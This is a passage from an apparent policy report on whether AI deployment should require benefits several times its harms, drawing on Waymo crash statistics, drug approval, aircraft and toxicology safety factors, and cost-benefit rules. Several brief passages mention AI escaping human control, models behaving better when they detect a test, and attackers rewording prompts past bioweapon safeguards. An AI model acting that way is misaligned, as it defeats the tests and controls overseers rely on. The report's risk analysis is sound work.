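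But the same survey shows why a regulator shouldn't copy these answers into a rule. The risk that half the South Korean respondents would accept from *ordinary* cars was about an eighth of the country's actual risk, and in China it was about a ninetieth, yet people still drive. And anyone unwilling to ride in a car that is 10% safer can decline the ride without a regulator's help. Public opinion is a reason to require a margin mainly because of the risk of a backlash, or because people on the street can't opt out.

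An accident in October 2023 has since tested the backlash theory. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year. But the industry survived. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one company's failure after an accident in which its car did not kill the pedestrian.

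A growing fleet can draw bad headlines for its total number of crashes even when its crash rate is falling. In October 2026 the news site Infobae reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, explained that the fleet had grown, the crash rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor.

### What driverless fleets have shown

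By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each crash in *Rise of the machines* (2026) and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Counting only the crashes that met this test, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin,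 where the sample was small, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

Whether Waymo meets a given standard depends on which crashes you count. RAND meant its three levels for deaths, but the table applies them to the available crash figures.

| Type of crash | Source | Reduction compared with human drivers | Strictest level met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 95% | 90% |
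| Any injury | Waymo | 82% | 75% |
| Any injury, without correcting for unreported human crashes | Calculated from Waymo's figures | 74% | 10% |
| Any injury | IIHS | 81% | 75% |
| Any crash worth reporting to the police | IIHS | 68% | 10% |

Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, and Waymo adjusts for this. Without the adjustment, its cars would narrowly miss the 75% level. The result also depends on which roads are used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, partly because it gives more weight to the busier areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Koopman adds that comparing new cars full of safety equipment with all human-driven cars, including 20-year-old cars and those driven by drunk drivers, makes the self-driving cars look safer.

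Even these figures don't establish the death rate. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), showing with 99% confidence that a car is safer than human drivers would take 482 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash. Waymo had driven about 437 million by June 2026. Koopman says no company has enough data yet to draw a credible conclusion about deaths.

Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate than large ones. At the human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a car that is really 10% safer has to drive about 70 million miles to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is safer at all. A car that is 82% safer needs less than a million. So a regulator who requires 95% confidence, even with no margin, will reject most slightly safer cars until they have driven tens of millions of miles or more. The thousandfold improvement assumed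 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* would take about 30 billion miles to verify. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo reported when it had driven about 170 million miles, that would take more than 140 years.

### Whether RAND was right

Waymo's record suggests that large safety improvements before deployment need not be as slow and difficult as Kalra and Groves thought. The Washington Times (2024) reported that after about 22 million miles, the company's cars had 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the 75% level. The cars were still a tiny part of the traffic, with driverless miles equal to about 0.02% of the miles people drove in the years and places that IIHS studied.

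Waymo's cars have improved more slowly since. Between 22 million and 271 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes rose from 73% to 82%, so the remaining crash rate fell by about a third as mileage grew twelvefold. Waymo added cities in that time, so this isn't a clean measure of learning. In the RAND scenario, cars become about 90% safer within 15 years because so many people use them, but Waymo achieved much of that improvement with a small fleet.

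A 75% standard would therefore probably have done much less harm than RAND feared, at least for Waymo. It might have delayed other companies far more. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Waymo is also one of the companies that survived, so its progress is weak evidence of how quickly a typical company could reach 75%.

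RAND's more basic claim, that delay leads to avoidable deaths, has held up better. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, a rule keeping them off the road for a year would have allowed about 46 such crashes. But the number is small because the fleet is small, and regulation is only one of the limits on its size. Zipper (2026) doubts that self-driving cars would bring "road safety nirvana" if US regulators stopped holding them back.

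### What the law requires

US federal law sets no level of safety that an automated driver must reach before launch. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explained that the traditional vehicle standards don't address automated driving. A company whose vehicle departs from those standards can ask for an exemption. *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards* (Fraade-Blanar and Kalra, 2017) reported that such a vehicle had to be at least as safe as the standard required, and that each exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Otherwise, regulators mostly act after launch, by collecting crash reports and ordering recalls for specific defects. Koopman notes that a car with a high crash rate and no identifiable defect would pass.

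Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard includes a margin over the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that there is no unreasonable risk, and gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* assumes society will demand a limit a hundred times stricter, at one death per billion hours. Neither law requires self-driving cars to be a fixed number of times safer than human drivers.

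### Drug approval

Drug regulators have faced the same two errors for much longer. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts trial designs that would let through 2.5% of useless drugs. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked what that error rate should be for each disease, given the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting one that works.

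For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, they found that the best error rate to accept was about 25%, ten times the conventional rate. A dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails, but loses a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best rate was between 1% and 2%, so the conventional standard was slightly too lenient. A single standard for all drugs is therefore too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

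The share of approved drugs that work depends on how many of the tested drugs work, as well as on the trials' false-positive rate. If that rate is 2.5% and trials detect 90% of the drugs that work, about 97% of approved drugs work when half of those tested do, but only 80% when a tenth do. To apply the formula to AI, a regulator needs a similar prior estimate of how many of the tested systems are beneficial before it can turn a test result into a probability of net benefit.

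### From cars to general-purpose AI

The confidence formula applies to any AI system, but in driving the loss from a bad approval is usually small, because a single crash usually kills a few people at most and a regulator can stop a dangerous fleet after 11 extra crashes. But every car in a fleet can share the same software fault, and Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* notes that RAND's model leaves out terrorists hacking the cars and using them as weapons. A general-purpose system that can escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon, is more like the hacked fleet than the single crash. If its first failure causes the whole 10,000-unit harm, a regulator can't step in before the harm is done.

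Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers, who cause injury crashes at a known rate. The benefit is crashes prevented and the harm is crashes caused, so nobody has to decide how much convenience is worth a life. Regulators could make the same comparison with human performance for an AI system that reads scans or answers tax questions. Catastrophic misuse has no such human baseline. A model could make fewer mistakes than the average employee at every ordinary task and still enable an attack that no employee could have carried out.

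Feedback on the roads is also fast. At Waymo's pace, a fleet covers the 3 million miles in the earlier example in less than a week. Injury crashes are hard to hide, and the company has to report them. AI companies get similar feedback about common errors, so RAND's case for early release applies to a customer-service chatbot, which improves with use and can do only limited damage in the meantime, but not to rare catastrophes. Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on its contractor platforms for nearly a year, and no visible accident revealed the problem.

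The confidence a regulator should require depends on how bad the dangerous case is. Suppose the example system is either harmless, with a gain of 100 units, or dangerous. If "dangerous" means a 1.2% chance of the 10,000-unit harm, the expected net loss is 20 units, and the regulator needs to be only 17% sure that the system is harmless. If it means a 20% chance, the regulator needs to be 95% sure. A few million miles of driving would show how dangerous a car is, but for a general-purpose system the regulator may have to choose the confidence level without knowing how bad the dangerous case is.

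## Safety factors in engineering and toxicology

Engineers must decide how strong to make a bridge without knowing the heaviest load it will ever carry, and toxicologists set safe doses for people using data from rats. Both use safety factors. In engineering, a safety factor is the required ratio of a design's strength to the load engineers expect it to bear. Safety factors are the obvious precedent for requiring an AI system's benefits to be several times its harms, provided the reasons for using them also apply to AI.

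### An aircraft wing

EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, the European rule for large aeroplanes, defines the limit load as the maximum load expected in service. Section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a safety factor of 1.5, so a wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes has to hold 150 tonnes. A wing that breaks at 140 tonnes fails, even though it can carry more than the limit load.

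Engineers chose safety factors mostly from experience. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to at least 1858 and reports that a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension in the 1860s. Aircraft designers in the early 1920s also used about 2. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) reports that the US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, though nobody had derived the number from a theory.

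Aircraft sometimes exceed the limit load. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, underwent forces of up to five times gravity, and landed safely.

NASA uses a factor of 1.4 for spacecraft to save weight. Zipay and colleagues give a formula for how the weight of an aircraft's structure changes with the factor, and a simple model of the chance that a load breaks the wing. For the model, they assume that loads follow a bell curve around zero and that the wing breaks at exactly the required strength. The table shows results from both the formula and the model.

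| Safety factor | Structural weight compared with 1.5 | Chance of breaking if the limit load is 3 standard deviations | Chance of breaking if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% less | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 1.4 | 4% less | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1.5 | Same | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 2.0 | 19% more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 32,000 |

A factor of 1.25 on a cautious limit load is much safer than a factor of 1.5 on a lax one. Similarly, a rule that requires benefits of ten times the harm could be strict or lenient, depending on whether "harm" means an upper bound or a best guess.

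The safety factor also depends on the drawbacks of making a structure stronger, such as added weight. In the 1990s, NASA's engineers agreed on a minimum of 1.4 for metal structures on both crewed and robotic spacecraft. They saw no need for a lower minimum for robotic spacecraft, because it would save too little weight to justify the extra risk of losing the spacecraft.

### What the factor covers

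Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson summarizes them, say that safety factors compensate for five things:

- loads higher than foreseen
- materials worse than foreseen
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Zipay and colleagues would reject most of this list. They say the aircraft factor covers unexpectedly high loads, the bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance, but not mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or missing bolts. If the spare strength saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, that is luck. The European space standard, ECSS (2019), falls in between, with factors that cover uncertainty about materials and manufacturing "but not a lack of engineering effort".

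Part of this disagreement is about what engineers should be allowed to rely on. Spare strength helps whatever the cause of the trouble, but it is limited. If an analyst overstates a wing's strength by 20%, a wing designed to hold 150 tonnes will break at 125. It survives the limit load of 100 tonnes, but not a storm that loads it with 130. An engineer who relies on spare strength to cover both storms and bad analysis therefore needs more of it. Likewise, if a regulator sets a margin for AI just large enough to correct for noisy tests, little is left for dangers that the tests missed.

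Zipay and colleagues particularly object to using a high safety factor as an excuse not to test. Some spacecraft programmes have used a factor of 2.0 for untested structures, NASA's Goddard centre recommends 2.6, and the launch shroud of the Skylab space station had a factor of 3.0. Engineers came to treat 2.0 as permission to skip the test, but no factor will make a structure safe if its designer misunderstood where the loads go.

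### Partial factors and a target probability

Modern building codes replace the single factor with several partial factors, at least one for the loads and one for the strength of the materials. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes the method. The engineer starts with cautious values, typically a load exceeded only 5% of the time and a strength that 95% of the material exceeds. The engineer then multiplies the load by one factor and divides the strength by another, and the design passes if the reduced strength at least equals the increased load. Some codes also raise the factors if people will be in or near the structure.

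Code writers can choose the factors to meet a target probability of failure. Suppose the heaviest load on a beam during its life is typically 10 tonnes but varies by about 20%, and the strength of the beams varies by about 15%, with both following bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If the code allows a one-in-10,000 chance of collapse, a typical beam has to hold about 25 tonnes. The cautious load is then 13.9 tonnes and the cautious strength 19.8 tonnes. Multiplying the load by a factor of 1.30 and dividing the strength by a factor of 1.09 both give about 18.1 tonnes, so the beam just passes. If the target is one in a million, the factors rise to 1.54 and 1.20, and a typical beam has to hold 33 tonnes.

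The engineer only has to multiply and divide, because the writers of the design code have already done the probability calculation. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* presents this method as a way to combine safety factors with probabilities in aerospace too.

### Whether probabilities should replace factors

Some engineers would replace safety factors with the probability of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* points out that load and strength both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it means much. Working with probabilities also lets a designer see where a structure is stronger than it needs to be. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project at the Technical University of Munich, looks for "hidden safety" in building codes, the extra strength that cautious simplifications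 in the models add beyond the stated factors.

The probability of failure is hard to estimate because it depends on extreme loads and weak materials, for which engineers have the least data. Suppose loads average 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. Measurements may fit a bell curve, a gamma distribution and a lognormal distribution about equally well, and the chance of a load above 13 tonnes is 7% or 8% under all three. But the chance of a load above 20 tonnes is one in 3.5 million under the bell curve, one in 29,000 under the gamma and one in 6,300 under the lognormal. Hansson considers this a major reason engineers still use safety factors even for variations they would rather treat as probabilities.

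Hansson's more basic argument concerns bad theory, unknown ways of failing and human error, the last three items on the list. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and if it is, the result could be disastrous.

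He is right about the lifeboats, but an expected-value calculation can give the same answer if it includes the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the boats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank. A cost of $1 billion per life then implies a one-in-100,000 chance of sinking. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 10% chance of sinking in that case, the overall chance of sinking rises to about one in 1,000 and the cost falls to about $10 million per life. That is a fair price for 40 years of life at $250,000 a year, the value Jones used in his growth models.

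The engineer needs some numbers like the 1% and the 10%, even if they are invented, as Hansson could object. Without them, the engineer can't tell when to stop adding lifeboats, because the possibility of error is also a reason for a second and a third set.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure helps, while safety factors deal with dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that probabilistic design should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but that engineers who use it still add quality checks and design for robustness.

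Clausen and Cantwell offer a good way to reconcile safety factors with expected value. They compare safety factors to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver who tried to calculate the expected value of each following distance would be dangerous, but we can still use expected value to judge whether three seconds is a good rule. Similarly, requiring a margin of benefit over risk can make sense if developers and regulators who follow that rule do better than those who try to calculate expected values.

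### The toxicologist's factor of 100

Toxicologists face much the same problem as engineers, but *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no sign that the two fields had ever discussed it with each other. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a safety factor of 100 for food additives. Experimenters find the highest daily dose at which they see no harm in animals, and the regulator divides it by 100. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person.

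Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace how the explanation for the hundredfold safety factor changed over time, though its size did not. In 1957 an international committee called the factor arbitrary but adequate, and meant it to cover differences between species, the greater size and variety of the human population, illness, poor estimates of how much people eat, and additives that make each other more harmful. By the early 1980s toxicologists explained it as ten for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by ten for the differences among humans. They no longer counted interactions between chemicals, partly because there were too many combinations to consider.

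In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each of the two tens in the 100-fold safety factor into a factor of 4 for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical and a factor of 2.5 for how sensitive the body's tissues are to it. He admitted that his limited data would have justified a factor of ten for absorption and breakdown alone when comparing animals with humans. But he chose numbers that still multiplied to 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

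Regulators can add more factors if the animal study was short or the data have gaps. For severe effects the total can reach 1,000 or even 5,000, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 by default requires a further factor of ten to protect infants and children from pesticide residues in food. In the rat example, the extra factor would cut the limit to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. The law allows a different margin only if reliable data show that it is safe.

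It is hard to find out whether a safety factor of 100 is enough. Martin and colleagues say that regulators generally accept a risk of between one in 100,000 and one in a million, which is far too small for animal experiments to detect. Even if none of the ten rats in a study falls ill, the true rate of illness could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 rats, it could be as high as 6%. A company that tests fewer animals will therefore tend to get a higher permitted dose. One remedy is to estimate the dose that causes a set amount of harm and use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval, so that better studies tend to lead to a higher limit.

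In October 2026, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed its uncertainty factors in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues). The guidance kept the factor of 100 for now, because regulators around the world use it and changing it would take international agreement. It recommended that a group of international experts examine the factor's basis, and that EFSA look into replacing it with probabilistic methods. An EFSA group that assessed pesticides and birth defects of the face and skull in 2022, in *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, had no information that cast doubt on the factor, and this lack of evidence against it is still the main argument for it after 72 years.

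### When cautious assumptions multiply

Critics think regulators' caution often goes much too far without anyone noticing. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how US agencies estimated cancer risk from chemicals. At each step, analysts chose a cautious assumption. They might assume that factories run at full capacity, that someone spends a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that people are as sensitive as the most sensitive strain of animal tested. Each choice can look reasonable, but the errors multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and analysts use twice the expected value of each, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

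The same thing could happen to an AI system. Suppose a system has benefits of 100 units and a true expected harm of 4, and the analysts estimate the harm by multiplying five numbers, each doubled for safety. Their estimate is 128, so the system fails even the bare rule, although its benefits are 25 times the true expected harm. If the regulator also requires Saunders's factor of ten, the benefits have to be 320 times the true expected harm, a margin that nobody chose. The regulator may believe that the rule requires only ten times.

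Cautious estimates can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If a regulator bans B and people use A instead, the ban has made them less safe.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want analysts to report expected values and leave any extra caution to decision-makers, which avoids counting the same doubt twice. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, the analysts should report about two in 100,000. But they concede that for some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, nobody can judge objectively how likely each estimate is to be correct, so the expected value depends on experts' guesses.

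Defenders of the safety factors reply that the factors are less cautious than they look. Martin and colleagues say that toxicologists meant the two factors of ten to be adequate for typical cases, not the worst ones. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, a chemical blinds rats. The highest harmless dose for rats is between 2 and 7.3 milligrams, and humans may be anywhere from 0.22 to 13 times as sensitive, so the highest harmless dose for humans is between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams. Dividing the 4 milligrams found in the experiment by ten gives a limit of 0.4 milligrams, which could be more than twice the highest harmless dose for humans. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency also disputed the idea, then popular in Congress, that risk experts are overcautious.

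When analysts multiply cautious estimates together, how far the result overshoots depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a typical error in each of the five numbers is a factor of 2, and the analysts use the 95th percentile for each. Their result is 300 times the middle estimate. If the errors are independent, the true 95th percentile of the product is only about 13 times the middle estimate, so the analysts have overshot by a factor of 23. If one mistake affects all five numbers equally, the true 95th percentile is 300 times the middle estimate, and they haven't overshot at all. Estimates of AI risk probably fall in between, since an analyst who underestimates what a model can do is likely to get several of the numbers wrong in the same direction.

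Regulators have found simple ways to limit how much safety factors compound. US rules for small aircraft require special factors for parts that wear out or vary in manufacture. But where several apply to one part, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special factors of safety* requires designers to use only the highest rather than multiply them together. EFSA's *Guidance on harmonised methodologies* recommends an extra factor when chemicals may interact, but its size should depend on how cautious the rest of the assessment already is. An AI regulator could follow either example, as long as developers disclose where they have been cautious.

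### How far the analogy with AI holds

A safety factor compares a structure's strength with the load on it, without weighing benefit against risk. An aircraft with a factor of 1.5 may still not be worth what it costs, and a valuable aircraft has to meet the same strength requirement as any other. In this respect safety factors are closer to risk thresholds than to a margin of benefit over risk.

A small error in the estimate also matters more when comparing load with strength than when comparing risk with benefit. A wing that meets a load 1% above its strength breaks, and everyone on board may die. If a system has benefits of 100 units and expected harm of 101, deploying it does one unit of net harm on average. An engineer therefore has good reason to keep loads well below strength. Approving AI systems that are slightly harmful on average does very little net harm, so the case for requiring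 a margin of benefit over risk has to rest on the chance that the estimate is badly wrong.

A safety margin also requires a smaller sacrifice in engineering than in AI deployment. An engineer whose beam fails the check can use a thicker beam, and raising an aircraft's safety factor from 1.4 to 1.5 adds only about 4% to the weight of its structure. When a regulator refuses an AI system, the public loses all of the system's benefits, at least until the developer can make it safer. The analogy is much stronger if the developer can easily fix the problem with better safeguards.

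A safety factor also works better when applied to the safeguards themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criterion for deployment, that its model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A safety factor of 5 would lower that to one in 100. But unlike the load on a structure, an attacker can search for weaknesses, rewording a question until the model answers. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success when the model answers one in 20, and still a 63% chance when it answers one in 100.

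Unlike steel, an AI model might behave better during a test if it can distinguish the test from real use. Even a large margin measured in the test may then not exist outside it. Engineers have a milder version of this problem with people. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later, which uses up some of the added safety.

Safety factors work well for wings partly because very large loads are rare. In the wing model with a limit load of three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 makes failure about 400 times less likely than it would be with no factor. If loads were heavy-tailed, so that doubling a load made it only four times rarer, the same factor would cut the chance of failure by just 56%. Nobody knows which of these patterns AI harms follow more closely.

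The Air Corps also had years of flying experience to draw on when it adopted the aircraft factor. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that a factor engineers have adjusted over decades in response to failures may contain knowledge whose origin people have forgotten. A factor of ten chosen for AI today has no such history. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes, however, that because most structures never collapse, even engineers generally don't know how much spare strength those structures have. If no structure built to a given factor has failed, the factor could be about right or several times too high.

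Toxicology is a closer precedent for AI than engineering is. Its regulators also have to extrapolate from tests on something other than the real case to risks too small to measure. They needed some number and chose a round one, a safety factor of 100. Their choice is an example of how to regulate under ignorance, but not evidence that a similar number would be right for AI.

Recent work on AI has drawn on other parts of safety engineering, especially the safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them, and considers it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI safety cases with those in established industries. It warns that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an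 existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. No finite benefit could then equal the expected harm, so any required ratio of benefit to harm would block every such system.

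## Margins in regulatory cost-benefit practice

Government economists compare benefits with costs, which is much closer to the decision about an AI system than the engineer's comparison of strength with load. They usually start from the rule that a project should go ahead if its benefits exceed its costs by any amount. Officials may require more than that for several reasons, only some of which apply to AI: to share out a limited budget, to correct forecasts that are usually too optimistic, to allow for estimation error, or to protect people who bear a risk without sharing the gain.

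### The bare rule in American regulation

In 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 barred federal agencies from issuing a regulation unless its potential benefits to society "outweigh" its potential costs. In 1993, President Clinton replaced it with Executive Order 12866, which allows an agency to adopt a regulation only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits "justify" its costs.

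The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reads the change from "outweigh" in Reagan's order to "justify" in Clinton's as a softening. Clinton's order recognises that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify, so an agency can adopt a rule that costs $100 million and has measured benefits of only $80 million if it judges the unmeasured benefits to be worth more than $20 million. Reagan's order also had agencies describe benefits that they couldn't express in money, so the two differ mostly in emphasis. Neither order requires benefits to exceed costs by a margin. Clinton's order also directs agencies to choose the option with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. In practice, this means tightening a rule until another dollar of cost adds only a dollar of benefit.

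Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns agencies not to substitute the benefit-cost ratio for net benefits. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023. Executive Order 14192 (White House, 2025) ordered the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, and the Center for Progressive Reform confirms that it did.

Clinton's order is still in force. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends it to historically independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, still used the order's definitions in July 2026 in its list *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026).

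But agencies now apply the test less consistently. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) points out that agencies must also repeal ten rules for each new one and offset its costs with the savings, a comparison that leaves benefits out. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes a budget-office memo that lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency declined to put a figure on the health benefits of limiting pollution from gas turbines because the estimates were too uncertain.

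Fraas and colleagues object that leaving out a figure makes the health effects less prominent in the decision. The same could easily happen with AI. If a regulator decided that the 0.8% chance of catastrophe was too uncertain to include, it would in effect be assuming that the chance was zero, and would value the example system at +100 instead of +20.

An American agency that wanted to require a margin for AI systems would have to show that the requirement itself passes the bare rule, counting the lost benefits of refused systems as costs. In the earlier comparison of well-tested and poorly tested systems, an agency could justify a margin of 8 units, which raised the average value per system, but not a margin of 20, which lowered it.

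### Hurdles that ration money

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds levees, dams and harbours. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress allowed such projects if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. The Corps still won't recommend a project for economic benefit unless it passes this test, which requires no set margin. But projects that pass may not get funded. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, presidents' budget requests largely left out projects with a benefit-cost ratio below 2.5.

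The required benefit-cost ratio has since fallen. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2025), an audit for Congress, reviewed the guidelines for 2018 to 2023 and gives a ratio of 2.0 in the latest version. Projects close to completion and flood measures that don't involve building structures need only 1.0. Projects that address a significant risk to human safety qualify separately.

The Congressional Research Service lists 13 projects whose benefits all exceeded their costs. Seven had benefit-cost ratios below the 2.5 threshold, including a project to protect the New Jersey coast from storms, which had a ratio of 1.9. Six would still fail if the threshold were 2.0. But the threshold applied to only a fifth of the $28.5 billion that the Army Corps of Engineers spent on construction from 2018 to 2023. Congress assigned $8.7 billion to projects it had picked itself, and $14.1 billion came from special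 acts, mostly the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The Corps used these guidelines to allocate the remaining $5.7 billion, which was annual funding.

The hurdle exists because Congress has authorised more projects than it pays for. Graham, the Corps's chief of engineers, described the 2027 budget to senators as focused on "high-performing projects and programs". Suppose the Corps has $200 million and four projects, each costing $100 million, with benefits of $500 million, $300 million, $180 million and $120 million. It should build the first two. The third has a ratio of 1.8, so its benefits exceed its costs, but building it would mean giving up a project with a ratio of at least 3. If Congress doubled the budget, all four should go ahead. This kind of hurdle depends on the budget and would exist even if every estimate were perfect.

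The UK Department for Transport uses the same ratio to rate projects' value for money as poor (below 1), low (1 to 1.5), medium (1.5 to 2), high (2 to 4) or very high (above 4). Under the department's earlier guidance, ministers would fund most projects rated high, some rated medium, very few rated low and none rated poor. The bands are less binding than the American hurdle, because officials can move a project to a different band to account for effects they can't value in money, and ministers can overrule the result.

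Rationing is mostly irrelevant to AI deployment, since approving one system doesn't use up money that another needs. A regulator may have too few testers, but then it should favour the systems with the most benefit per hour of testing, not per unit of risk. Rationing does matter if the regulator caps the total risk from all AI systems. Suppose it allows 200 units of expected harm a year and receives three proposals: a system with benefits of 600 and expected harm of 60, one with 400 and 100, and the example system, with 100 and 80. The first two use up 160 units, so the example system no longer fits. The cap has created a required ratio of benefit to risk somewhere between 1.25 and 4. Without the cap all three systems should go ahead, so justifying this margin requires justifying the cap.

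The ratio also depends heavily on the discount rate. When the Corps designed a floodwall and levee for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, it used a rate of 4.125% a year, which gave a ratio of 1.2 and a net gain of $32 million. The budget office uses 7%, which gives a ratio of 0.69 and a net loss of $7 million. Most of the costs come in the first five years and the benefits over the following decades, so a higher rate makes the project look worse.

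An AI system's benefits may instead come before its harms. If the example system's benefits come at once and its expected harm ten years later, discounting at 7% cuts the harm from 80 to about 41 units and raises the ratio to 2.5. At 3.125%, the rate the Corps used for planning in 2016, the ratio is only 1.7. A rule that required a ratio of 2 would therefore approve the system at 7% and refuse it at 3.125%. It would be more lenient at the higher rate, even though a higher rate makes dams harder to justify.

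### Forecasts that are usually too rosy

Under UK Treasury guidance, departments raise their cost estimates to correct for optimism bias, the tendency of planners to expect lower costs, faster work and larger benefits than they get. The standard uplifts come from a 2002 study of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. They go up to 44% for ordinary civil engineering, 66% for unusual civil engineering, and 200% for equipment and development projects, a category that includes software. A department starts with the highest uplift for its type of project and lowers it as it deals with the causes of past overruns. For ordinary civil engineering, the uplift can fall to 3%.

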